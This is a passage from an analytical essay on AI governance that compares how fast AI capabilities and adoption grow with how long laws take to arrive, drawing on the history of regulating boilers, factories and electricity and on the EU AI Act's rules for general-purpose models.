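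A traffic agency can adapt to self-driving cars by adding to what it already does, but the hacking case calls for new powers, new expertise and cooperation between countries. Dafoe expects adaptation to be harder the further a problem lies from any competent, legitimate institution. Even a clear public benefit may not be enough to make institutions adapt. Libraries could offer free digital copies of many old books, and organisations are willing to scan them, but the US Congress has failed to update copyright law to allow it.

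These tests are a better guide to the scope of governance than the size of the economic change is. They justify new institutions where the effects of AI have outgrown the old ones. The traffic agency would still largely regulate self-driving cars, however many people buy them.

### When the prize affects the risk

Competition between great powers is the exception, because the expected size of the change matters directly. If leaders think AI will decide which country is richest and strongest, they have a reason to take risks to get it first. Dafoe illustrates this with the war of attrition, a model in which two rivals keep accepting more risk until one gives up. Under standard simplifying assumptions, each accepts risks worth about a third of the prize. A leader who valued winning as much as avoiding a nuclear war might therefore accept up to a 33% chance of one.

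The model is crude, and the number is only an illustration. Dafoe thinks real leaders could do worse, since they may be overconfident or unable to see how much risk the other side is taking. A bigger prize still makes racing more attractive, and neither country can safely stop alone, which is a good argument for governing some AI internationally.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect such a race in the civilian use of AI. A country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI harms mostly its own patients, so it has a reason to regulate that use whatever other countries do. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one in nuclear weapons. They leave military AI out of their analysis and discuss deliberate misuse separately from accidents. Their argument is therefore compatible with Dafoe's. National rules may be enough for medical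 software, but not for AI that states use against each other.

Most proposals for international governance concern this kind of rivalry. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI and verify that both comply. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026) calls for a global security architecture that keeps relations between competitors stable. Verification would be difficult because, as Dafoe points out, AI is more widely spread than nuclear technology and harder to separate into peaceful and dangerous uses.

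### Acting too early and acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that anyone regulating a new technology faces. While the technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Around 1900, for example, a city could easily have planned for fewer cars, but few people foresaw suburbs that would be unlivable without one. By the 1960s the problem was obvious, but the roads and houses were already built.

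AI's social effects have also been hard to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while a widely predicted wave of election manipulation had not happened. They add that Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 forecast of AI progress was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. An early rule aimed at a specific social harm may therefore target the wrong harm.

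Besides the Collingridge dilemma of knowledge and control, governance faces a related pacing problem. Legislatures and regulators move more slowly than a fast-changing industry, so a rule can be out of date when it takes effect. The EU AI Act is an example. Hadfield recounts that the 2021 proposal was modeled on product safety law and focused on particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers had to add requirements for generative AI in the last stages of the legislation.

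Some people conclude from the pacing problem that governments should start early because they are slow, while Cato concludes that they should hold back because their rules may be obsolete before anyone applies them. Each conclusion is reasonable for a different part of the law. A detailed list of tests for a chatbot will probably become outdated, but a legal power to obtain test results from developers, whatever the tests are, should last much longer and would take just as long to enact.

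Hadfield's main argument builds on this difference. She thinks transformative AI requires new legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and processes that produce and apply rules, as well as the rules themselves. She makes three proposals:

- **A registry of frontier models.** Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained their most advanced models, how they tested them and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration could quickly halt its use.
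- **A registry of AI agents.** If an agent ordered goods and never paid, the supplier would need to know whom to sue. Registration would link the agent to a responsible person or company, or allow it to be sued directly if the law gave it that status.
- **Regulatory markets.** The government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to work out how AI companies should meet it. AI companies would have to hire one of these firms, and a firm whose methods failed to achieve the goal could lose its licence.

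The model registry is a good response to Collingridge's dilemma because it costs fairly little, leaves most later choices open and gives the government information while the technology is still easy to change. But disclosure prevents nothing unless someone can understand what developers disclose and has the power to respond.

The proposal for regulatory markets, which Hadfield developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is riskier. Private regulators would have an incentive to attract clients by being lenient. Hadfield relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, and concedes that the system's integrity depends on the government's ability to regulate the regulators. That may be feasible for car accidents, which are easy to count, but it is much harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a regulator with poor methods could look successful for years.

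### Two clocks

How late a law arrives depends on what changes while people are writing it. The EU AI Act was proposed in April 2021, and the first fines on providers of general-purpose models were set for August 2026, about 64 months later.

Suppose also that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and that the share of firms using AI rises by four percentage points every eight months. In 64 months, task length doubles 16 times while adoption rises by 32 points. The table also shows the results if the law takes less than 64 months.

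| Time from proposal to enforcement | Doublings of capability | Growth in task length | Rise in adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 months | 16 | 65,536 times | 32 points |
| 32 months | 8 | 256 times | 16 points |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | 6 points |

An AI system that could do one-minute tasks at the start could do tasks of about 1,100 hours by the end, or roughly half a year of full-time work. Adoption would go from, say, 18% of firms to 50%. That is a large change, but a legislature could recognise it and adjust along the way, whereas a law written for the one-minute system would probably be useless by the end.

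Neither trend is certain to last five years. Task length is also a poor measure of danger, since a system that can work 65,536 times as long isn't 65,536 times as harmful. The example shows only that the same delay can be tolerable if harm grows at the pace of one trend and disastrous if it grows at the pace of the other, so urgency depends on which pace the harm follows.

Job losses from AI depend mostly on adoption, because employers have to use AI before they can replace anyone with it. Counting users may exaggerate the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Cyberattacks depend more on capability, because a handful of attackers with a powerful enough model could do great damage before most firms had adopted it.

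Some kinds of adoption are also very fast. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, as Kolt notes. A chatbot that encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves can therefore reach many of them long before hospitals or banks have changed how they work. A regulator who looked only at business surveys would underestimate how urgent such risks are.

The delay between AI's development and its adoption can itself be dangerous. If criminals use each new model as soon as it appears while hospitals take years to improve their computer security, the hospitals become less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Only defenders who adopt AI get this benefit, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage adoption.

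### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity is one, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that before a better model has much effect, it has to become a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. They think AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use rather than its development, so governments have many opportunities to intervene even if capabilities improve very quickly.

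Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and safety is a major reason why. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

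They infer from slow diffusion that policy should aim for resilience. This means preparing to limit damage when something goes wrong, because nobody can predict and prevent every harm. They recommend measures that would help whether AI progress is fast or slow, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They would leave most safety rules to each sector's regulators.

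Self-driving cars are their best example of sector rules working. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Social media is their counterexample, because regulators were slow to act. People can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to users. Sector rules therefore work best where a harm is visible and has a clear cause.

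Narayanan and Kapoor strongly oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many organisations can have powerful AI. If most products relied on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They acknowledge that the choice is a dilemma. Making powerful models widely available would strengthen many defenders, but it could also make a dangerously capable system impossible to contain.

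AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that AI will diffuse slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's judgements about what it cannot do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better software cannot remove obstacles outside the software. For example, an AI system that had improved itself would still need a licence to practise medicine.

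That reply is convincing for medicine but not for crime, since hackers don't wait for regulatory approval to use AI. Even in medicine, diffusion is slow partly because of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as one reason AI spreads slowly in risky areas. It would therefore be a mistake to treat slow diffusion as a reason to relax that regulation.

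Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is correct, because slow adoption so far is weak evidence of how fast AI would spread if it replaced workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that safety regulation would be harder if adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene in time. They want policymakers to track adoption and be ready to change course. Their argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. As Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out, it doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

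Cato's approach of regulating specific harms has a similar strength and limit. If someone uses AI to commit fraud, the law against fraud already applies, and a new AI statute may add only paperwork. But a legislature must identify a harm before it can write a rule against it. Identifying the harm takes a long time when the cause is disputed, as with social media, and waiting is unacceptable when the first occurrence might be a catastrophe.

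The two camps agree on more policy than one would expect from their forecasts. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* co-authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligent AI causes human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to an AI-generated abstract, which may be unreliable, the shared recommendations include transparency, independent audits and the ability of states to track AI's progress. These measures would give both sides evidence about whose forecast was right.

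### Triggers

Evidence is of little use if a government needs another five years to respond to it. A trigger avoids part of that delay by settling the response in advance. For example, a law could require that once a model can break into a typical company's network without human help, its developer pay for independent tests and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

People with very different forecasts can support such a law. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the duty to impose almost no burden, and someone who expects it next year will be glad to have the law in place. A fixed starting date is a worse compromise because it will be too early for one and too late for the other. They still have to agree on what the duty should be, and a trigger cannot settle whether the government should have that power at all.

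The main weakness is that somebody has to notice in time that the condition has been met. Suppose a regulator tests models once a year and the duty takes six months to come into force. If models pass the threshold just after a test, the delay is 18 months. If the length of task models can do doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time. To have the duty in force before models could do eight-hour tasks, the law would have to set the threshold at tasks of about 21 minutes.

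A threshold that low would catch many harmless models. Faster measurement allows a higher threshold, which could be four hours if the whole delay were only four months. Spending on frequent testing therefore also reduces the burden on developers. A trigger based on adoption is far less sensitive to delay, since adoption would rise by only nine points in 18 months at the pace assumed above.

The regulator also needs something to measure. Training compute is relatively easy to count and can be estimated before training begins, but it is only loosely related to harm. Tests of what a model can do are more closely related to harm, but they come later. Reports of actual damage are the most relevant evidence, but they come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Hadfield set the original threshold for her registry just above the size of GPT-4 to mark the point where governments lacked information, rather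 than the point where danger began. A threshold chosen for that reason is a sensible basis for requiring disclosure, but a poor basis for a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor plan to develop an early-warning system that would detect when AI agents reach the capabilities needed for major effects in particular fields. They regard such capabilities as "necessary but not always sufficient" for those effects, which suggests using more than one trigger for governance measures. Evidence that agents have a capability could trigger preparations, and evidence of wide use could trigger the more burdensome duties. For hacking or weapons, where a few users are enough to cause major effects, evidence of the capability might have to trigger both.

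AI companies hold much of the information, and outsiders who can only send questions to a model may not learn how it was trained or what filters affect its answers. A developer that runs its own tests has an interest in a result just below the threshold. Independent testers therefore need access to the model, and to internal versions if the danger could arise before release.

The law must also specify what happens when a model passes the threshold. If the law only permits the regulator to act, the argument about AI's dangers will start again when there is least time for it. If the duty begins automatically, a faulty test will trigger it for the wrong model, so developers need a quick way to challenge the result.

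## How earlier transformations of production were regulated

Governments mostly regulated steam engines, cotton mills and electric lighting after these technologies had killed or injured people. They had not written triggers for regulation into law before the technologies spread. By the time governments acted, engineers or insurers had often drawn up voluntary rules, which sometimes helped bring about binding ones and sometimes delayed them.

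### Steam boilers

Boulton and Watt began selling engines to British manufacturers in about 1780. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* explains that explosions were rare at first because boilers seldom worked above 10 pounds per square inch. The high-pressure engines of the 19th century used more than 30. Some operators put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure further, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers. Recorded deaths from explosions rose from 3 in the first decade of the century to 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records explain part of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the amount of steam power in use.

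The first response to boiler explosions was voluntary. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester whose inspectors examined members' boilers. They wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Insurers offered a similar service from 1859. By 1870, fewer than one boiler in five had any independent inspection, and the owners who paid for it were reportedly the careful ones. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy. Many policies covered only about £100, so insurers had little to lose from an explosion and sometimes did not inspect.

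Parliament considered compulsory boiler inspection in 1869 and 1870, and the inspection companies lobbied against it. The chairman of the parliamentary inquiry sat on the Manchester association's committee. The inquiry rejected compulsion, partly because it feared that owners would leave safety to the inspectors. That argument assumes owners already had a strong reason to be careful. But a boiler-maker told the inquiry that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion", and injured workers hardly ever won damages.

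By 1876 the association was proposing legislation to the Home Secretary, according to records held by the Science Museum Group. Its president sponsored the law that passed in 1882. Section 5 of the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* required owners to report an explosion within 24 hours, and the Board of Trade could investigate. The Act did not require boiler inspections or tests for operators, which the trade unions wanted. Parliament did not set general safety rules for factory boilers until 1901. Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed state intervention.

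The United States regulated passenger steamboats much sooner. They entered commercial service in 1807, and Alabama required inspections from 1826. Other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls their laws virtually ineffective because they applied only to travel within each state. Congress required inspections in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people. The new inspectors had no standards to apply, and their only income was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each inspection. The private regulators that Hadfield proposes for AI would also be paid by the companies they regulate. In 1852 Congress set up a federal inspection service, which licensed engineers and tested boilers each year at one and a half times their working pressure.

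*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) measured the effects of both laws on the western rivers. It found no effect from the first. After the second, passed in 1852, it estimated that explosions per person-mile were about 60% lower than the earlier trend predicted. The paper is a first draft, and some of the improvement may be due to better water pumps, which spread just before the 1852 law.

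Their data also show that steamboats were getting safer before the law had any effect. Explosions per person-mile fell by about 80% between the late 1820s and around 1850. But people travelled so much more that deaths rose from about 18 a year to more than 160. An industry's claim that its product is steadily getting safer can therefore be true at the same time as the public's complaint that it is killing more people.

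Regulation took longest to reach American factory boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, wrote specifications that other firms soon adopted. In January 1871 its inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 163 dangerous defects, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). State legislators still rejected inspection laws because they did not want to burden the owners of portable boilers on farms and oil wells. Yet country districts had 1,985 of the 2,142 explosions reported between 1886 and 1896, according to an article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

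In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed a boiler law in 1907, after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped overcome manufacturers' objections to "needless government interference", according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). ASME had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, and in 1911 it formed a committee to write a fuller one. The 1914 edition of the new code appeared in 1915. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote this code into law, as ASME's *Engineering History* recounts.

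Voluntary boiler inspection in Manchester gave Parliament a reason not to legislate, while American legislators could adopt voluntary boiler standards as the technical text of their laws. Much of the difference arose because the American Society of Mechanical Engineers supported a law, whereas the Manchester association was founded partly to prevent one.

### Factories

Large cotton mills spread in Britain from the 1770s. The treatment of children in them was notorious by 1801, when a court sentenced a factory master to twelve months' hard labour for assaulting and overworking an apprentice. The following year Parliament passed the first factory act, whose chief promoter, Sir Robert Peel, owned mills himself.

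The 1802 Act told magistrates to appoint visitors to the mills, but Innes finds in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that the visitors rarely reported and that owners increasingly failed to register. Peel was one of the few who kept registering. The Act also protected only apprentices, so owners could avoid it by hiring other children. Although it was legally binding, in practice it worked like a voluntary code that few firms followed.

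A popular campaign and official reports of cruelty to children led to a stronger law in 1833. It banned children under nine from textile mills and limited those aged 9 to 13 to eight hours a day. More importantly, it created salaried inspectors, who at first could fine offenders on the spot. There were only four inspectors, and Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* describes their difficulty in checking children's ages. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that mills also ran for longer than a child could legally work, so an inspector could hardly tell how long any one child had been there.

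Factory inspectors could act only on the harms that Parliament had listed, which included children's working hours but not unsafe boilers. After a fatal boiler explosion at Johnstone in Scotland in 1851, one inspector reported that the explosion was outside his authority.

### Electricity

Companies began selling electric light in about 1880. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) is the most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI from this period, but it warns readers to be cautious. Neither author is a historian, they spent about two weeks on the research, and Clarke thinks the post more likely than not contains an important error. Its dates are more reliable than its explanations of why people acted.

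Fire insurers were the first to set rules for electrical wiring. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for electrical installations in 1881, and insurers charged less to cover buildings that met them. In Britain, Parliament asked a society of electrical engineers to write wiring rules in 1882. American insurers and professional bodies produced the National Electrical Code in 1897, and a testing laboratory published a list of approved devices in 1898. Fire insurers had a stronger interest in wiring than British insurers had in boilers, because fire insurers paid for the building when it burned down.

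Overhead wires were a separate danger. In 1889 a lineman died in a tangle of wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan that included several city politicians. Electricity companies had gone to court to resist regulation, but New York now forced them to bury their high-voltage wires. For a time the city switched off most of its electricity supply to do the work.

Rules on ownership and prices addressed monopoly in electricity supply, and came separately from the wiring code, which addressed safety. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out a private supplier after 21 years. Investors considered this too short, and Parliament extended it to 42 years in 1888. In the United States, New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity prices in 1907, and many other states followed.

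Clarke and Cooke draw eight lessons:

- Accidents can prompt regulation.
- People use accidents to advance their own aims.
- Technical experts have a lot of influence over early rules.
- Regulation does not have to hold back innovation.
- The best form of regulation changes as a technology matures.
- The need for compatible devices is a chance to set global standards.
- Unexpected groups, such as insurers, can drive safety rules.
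- People already accept monitoring and limits on their use of a technology, through electricity meters and fuse boxes.

Thomas Edison's conduct illustrates the second lesson. He sold direct current and used the deaths in New York to argue for banning his competitors' alternating current, but he opposed the more useful remedy of burying the wires. The first lesson needs a qualification, since Britain had 904 recorded boiler explosions between 1800 and 1869 and still rejected compulsory inspection.

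Their evidence on innovation is weaker. They point out that Britain caught up with American practice within nine years of creating a public board to build a national grid. This shows that a government can help an industry by investing in shared infrastructure, but not that safety rules are harmless to innovation. The comparison with meters is also incomplete, because meters exist mainly so that suppliers can bill customers. Cloud companies measure computing use for the same reason, and the harder step would be giving those records to a regulator.

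### When experts police themselves

Scientists have sometimes tried to control a technology before it did any damage. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser in *Issues in Science and Technology*, compares several of these attempts and concludes that self-policing by experts is never enough.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. They refused, but some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that papers were missing, took this as confirmation that fission could produce a weapon, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously. After the war the American government replaced voluntary restraint with strict secrecy, which officials also used against scientists who criticised them. The Soviet Union still built its own bombs within a few years.

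Biologists were more successful in the 1970s. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and worried that they might create dangerous bacteria. Leading researchers called for a voluntary pause, which most of the field respected, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to propose safety rules. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these rules for the research it funded. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then threatened to ban the research completely. A local board met publicly twice a week that autumn and added its own requirements, including regular laboratory inspections. The city made the rules binding in February 1977.

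Aidinoff and Kaiser credit this public process with building the trust that later made Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the rules clearly did not drive the industry away. It is unknown whether the rules prevented an accident, because the danger may have been smaller than the biologists feared. Self-policing also did more than "never enough" suggests, since the pause held long enough for other people to get involved and the scientists supplied most of the technical content of the later rules.

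### How long the rules took

The table counts a safety rule as enforced only once officials could make firms obey it. The starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Commercial use | Visible harm | Voluntary standard | Enforced safety rule | Delay from use | Delay from harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factory boilers | 1780 | 1800s | 1855 | 1901 | 120 years | 95 years |
| Massachusetts factory boilers | Early 1800s | By the 1850s | After 1866 | 1907 | 100 years | Over 50 years |
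| British cotton mills | 1770s | By 1801 | None comparable | 1833 | 60 years | Over 30 years |
| American passenger steamboats | 1807 | By 1816 | None comparable | 1852 | 45 years | Over 35 years |
| Electric wires in New York | 1880 | 1880s | 1881 | 1889 | 9 years | Under 9 years |
| DNA research in Cambridge | After the rule | None known | 1975 | 1977 | None | None |

These delays depended more on who was hurt and who had to pay than on the technology's economic importance. Steam made its largest measured contribution to British growth between 1850 and 1870, when factory boilers had no safety law. Boilers mostly killed workers, who could rarely sue. Electric wires, by contrast, hung over public streets that the city controlled, endangered politicians and their voters, and set fire to insured buildings.

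A large economic change may not produce governance of a matching size. If AI mainly harms people with little political influence, such as job applicants whom a faulty system rejects, a government could leave the harm unregulated for decades even while AI transforms the economy.

### Particular uses and wider institutions

Most of these rules covered particular uses of a technology instead of the technology itself. Britain regulated boilers on trains and passenger ships decades before it regulated the same equipment in mills. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported in 1853 that the American law of 1852 exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons. American courts have largely kept lie detector results out of criminal trials since the 1920s, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were using lie detectors on job applicants and staff more than a million times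 a year.

ASME's code is the main exception. It set requirements for the boiler itself, wherever it was used, and outlasted most of the laws on particular uses. This was possible because boilers fail in much the same way in a shoe factory as in a laundry. The precedent supports rules for AI models themselves, but only for dangers that stay much the same wherever people use the model.

Safety rules also came sooner than public schooling and social insurance. The 1833 Act required two hours of schooling a day for younger factory children but, as Education in the UK's *Factories Act 1833* notes, provided no money for it. England did not make school compulsory for all young children until 1880. National insurance against sickness and unemployment came in 1911, well over a century after the first large mills and long after Engels' pause had ended. A school system needs teachers, buildings and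 permanent tax revenue, while an inspectorate can start with four people.

### If the change took only years

All the industrial technologies in the table spread gradually, so their history is a guide to governing AI if AI develops like earlier general purpose technologies. Even when technology spread gradually, slow regulation was tolerable mainly for people who did not work near dangers such as boilers. If AI replaced most human labour within ten years, a response as slow as New York's to its electric wires, which took nine years, would last nearly the whole transition. Clarke and Cooke expect AI to move faster than electricity because a trained model is cheap to run and AI may speed up its own development, though they admit both reasons are rough.

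Irreversible harm would be a separate problem from speed. Boiler engineers learned from hundreds of explosions, which each destroyed one building and left wreckage to examine. The 1882 Act depended on this, since it did little except collect information about failures. A government cannot use that method for an accident it could not recover from. It would have to learn from tests, near misses and smaller failures, and be willing to act on them before anyone had proved the larger danger.

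The DNA rules show that this is possible under favourable conditions. The work took place in a limited number of laboratories, many of which depended on one public funder, and researchers who paused lost time and publications but little revenue. AI companies have investors and paying customers, which makes a voluntary pause harder to sustain. However, the most advanced models come from a small number of developers, so a regulator would know which developers to oversee.

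New York could deal with its dangerous wires by switching off most of its electricity because people still had gas lamps and candles, and many celebrated the New Year of 1890 by their light. A few decades later, the same shutdown would have stopped factories and trams. The alternatives to AI may disappear in a similar way. A government that wants to be able to suspend a dangerous AI service would need hospitals and banks to keep another way of working, which is much easier to arrange before they have let go of the staff who know how to do it.

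## Combining soft and hard governance of AI

Governments are now combining voluntary and binding rules for AI. As with steam boilers, the results depend largely on whether the voluntary rules support a law or replace it.

### How voluntary rules relate to law

A voluntary rule can be a forerunner of law, as the biologists' safety rules were in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It can supply technical detail that a statute leaves out, as the engineers' boiler code did for American states. It can also substitute for law where a legislature cannot act. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, gives the example of American film and video game ratings, which industry bodies developed because the constitutional protection of free speech blocked most laws on content. An industry can also use a voluntary rule to forestall a law, as the boiler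 owners of Manchester did.

It is hard to tell whether soft governance is a substitute for a law or an attempt to forestall one, because that depends on what the legislature would otherwise have done. The same AI company safety policy could be a substitute in a country with no plans to legislate and help defeat a bill in another.

### Choosing what to make binding

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who study international relations, describe a rule as harder or softer in three respects:

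- **Obligation:** whether the rule legally binds the parties.
- **Precision:** how exactly it states what they must do.
- **Delegation:** whether a third party, such as a court, interprets and enforces it.

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts this scheme and summarises the trade-offs. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, and courts can settle points that the drafters overlooked. But hard law takes longer to negotiate than soft law and is difficult to change afterwards. Soft law is better suited to uncertainty and lets companies and professional bodies take part. Governments may also promise more under soft law, because nobody can take them to court for falling short.

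Hard law suits cases where cooperation is very valuable and cheating is tempting and harmful to others, while soft law suits cases where the facts are uncertain or there are many parties. Advanced AI has both sets of features. For example, a developer that skips safety tests can gain on its rivals, but nobody knows which tests will matter in three years.

A legislature can get around this by making some features of a rule harder than others. It can make the duty binding and give an authority the power to enforce it, but leave the exact tests to a code that experts revise.

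Widespread compliance does not prove that a hard or soft rule works. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule changed the behaviour. If five AI companies promise to run tests they were already running, all five will comply without changing their behaviour.

### Soft law as the usual method

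Thierer, writing for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, argues that soft law has already become the normal way to govern new technology in the United States. He says that Congress is overloaded, that technology changes faster than Congress can legislate, and that existing rules are rarely updated. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that the government had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once.

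His main example is driverless cars. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested that it might certify these cars before sale and approve later changes to their software. A year later it switched to recommendations, and its documents began to use "should consider" where older rules had used "must". Congress kept discussing a national law without passing one, so state laws and industry practice governed the cars instead.

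The Deloitte survey is better evidence of neglect than of harm, since some rules, such as a ban on dumping mercury in a river, may never need an update. The guidance on driverless cars also had legal backing, because regulators could investigate crashes and order recalls, and injured people could sue. Thierer acknowledges that soft law operates "in the shadow of hard law", and he accepts formal restrictions, sometimes including bans, where harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. His argument is therefore much stronger for delivery robots than for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

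Soft rules can also multiply until nobody knows which ones to follow. Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach counted over a dozen significant voluntary initiatives for nanotechnology alone. They propose a coordination committee for each emerging technology in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The committee would track existing rules, bring companies, agencies and critics together, and recommend ways to close the gaps. It would have to look for a voluntary solution first and propose legislation only if that was impossible or not enough. It could also pressure an industry by warning that it would otherwise recommend a more bureaucratic law. Wallach and Marchant (2018) apply the idea to AI and robotics in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*.

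Such a committee would need independent funding. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, depended mainly on companies that paid $50,000 a year to belong, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join.

Trying voluntary measures first is also risky when a technology advances quickly. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year trial of a voluntary scheme. The committee could therefore draft a law at the start that would take effect if the scheme failed.

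### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has built the most complete combination of hard and soft rules so far. The AI Act sets binding duties, a voluntary code explains how to fulfil them, and the European Commission can punish providers that breach those duties.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

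The European Commission describes systemic risks as large-scale harms from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not mass unemployment.

The threshold of 10^25 floating point operations only creates a presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider contesting this presumption must base its argument on what the model can do. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

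To decide, the Commission considers the criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). They include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people have registered to use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

These criteria matter because computing power is a poor guide to influence. A fairly small model that thousands of companies relied on could still come to the Commission's attention.

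The Act includes little detail on how to test a model or how secure it must be. Those details are in the code of practice, which independent experts wrote with input from companies and other groups. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models.

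Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises less paperwork for companies that sign, and its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* says the Commission will concentrate on whether they follow the code. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Act supplies the obligation and delegation, and the code supplies most of the precision.

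Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that Meta considered the code too restrictive, that xAI complained of "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the original list. Meta and the Chinese developers still have the same duties under the Act as everyone else if they offer their models in the EU, whereas they could have avoided all duties under a purely voluntary scheme by not signing.

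The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* reports that Meta did sign a later code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had joined that code by August 2026. Labelling requires less of a company than managing catastrophic risk does, so this is only weak evidence that the Commission's approach has persuaded its critics.

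#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

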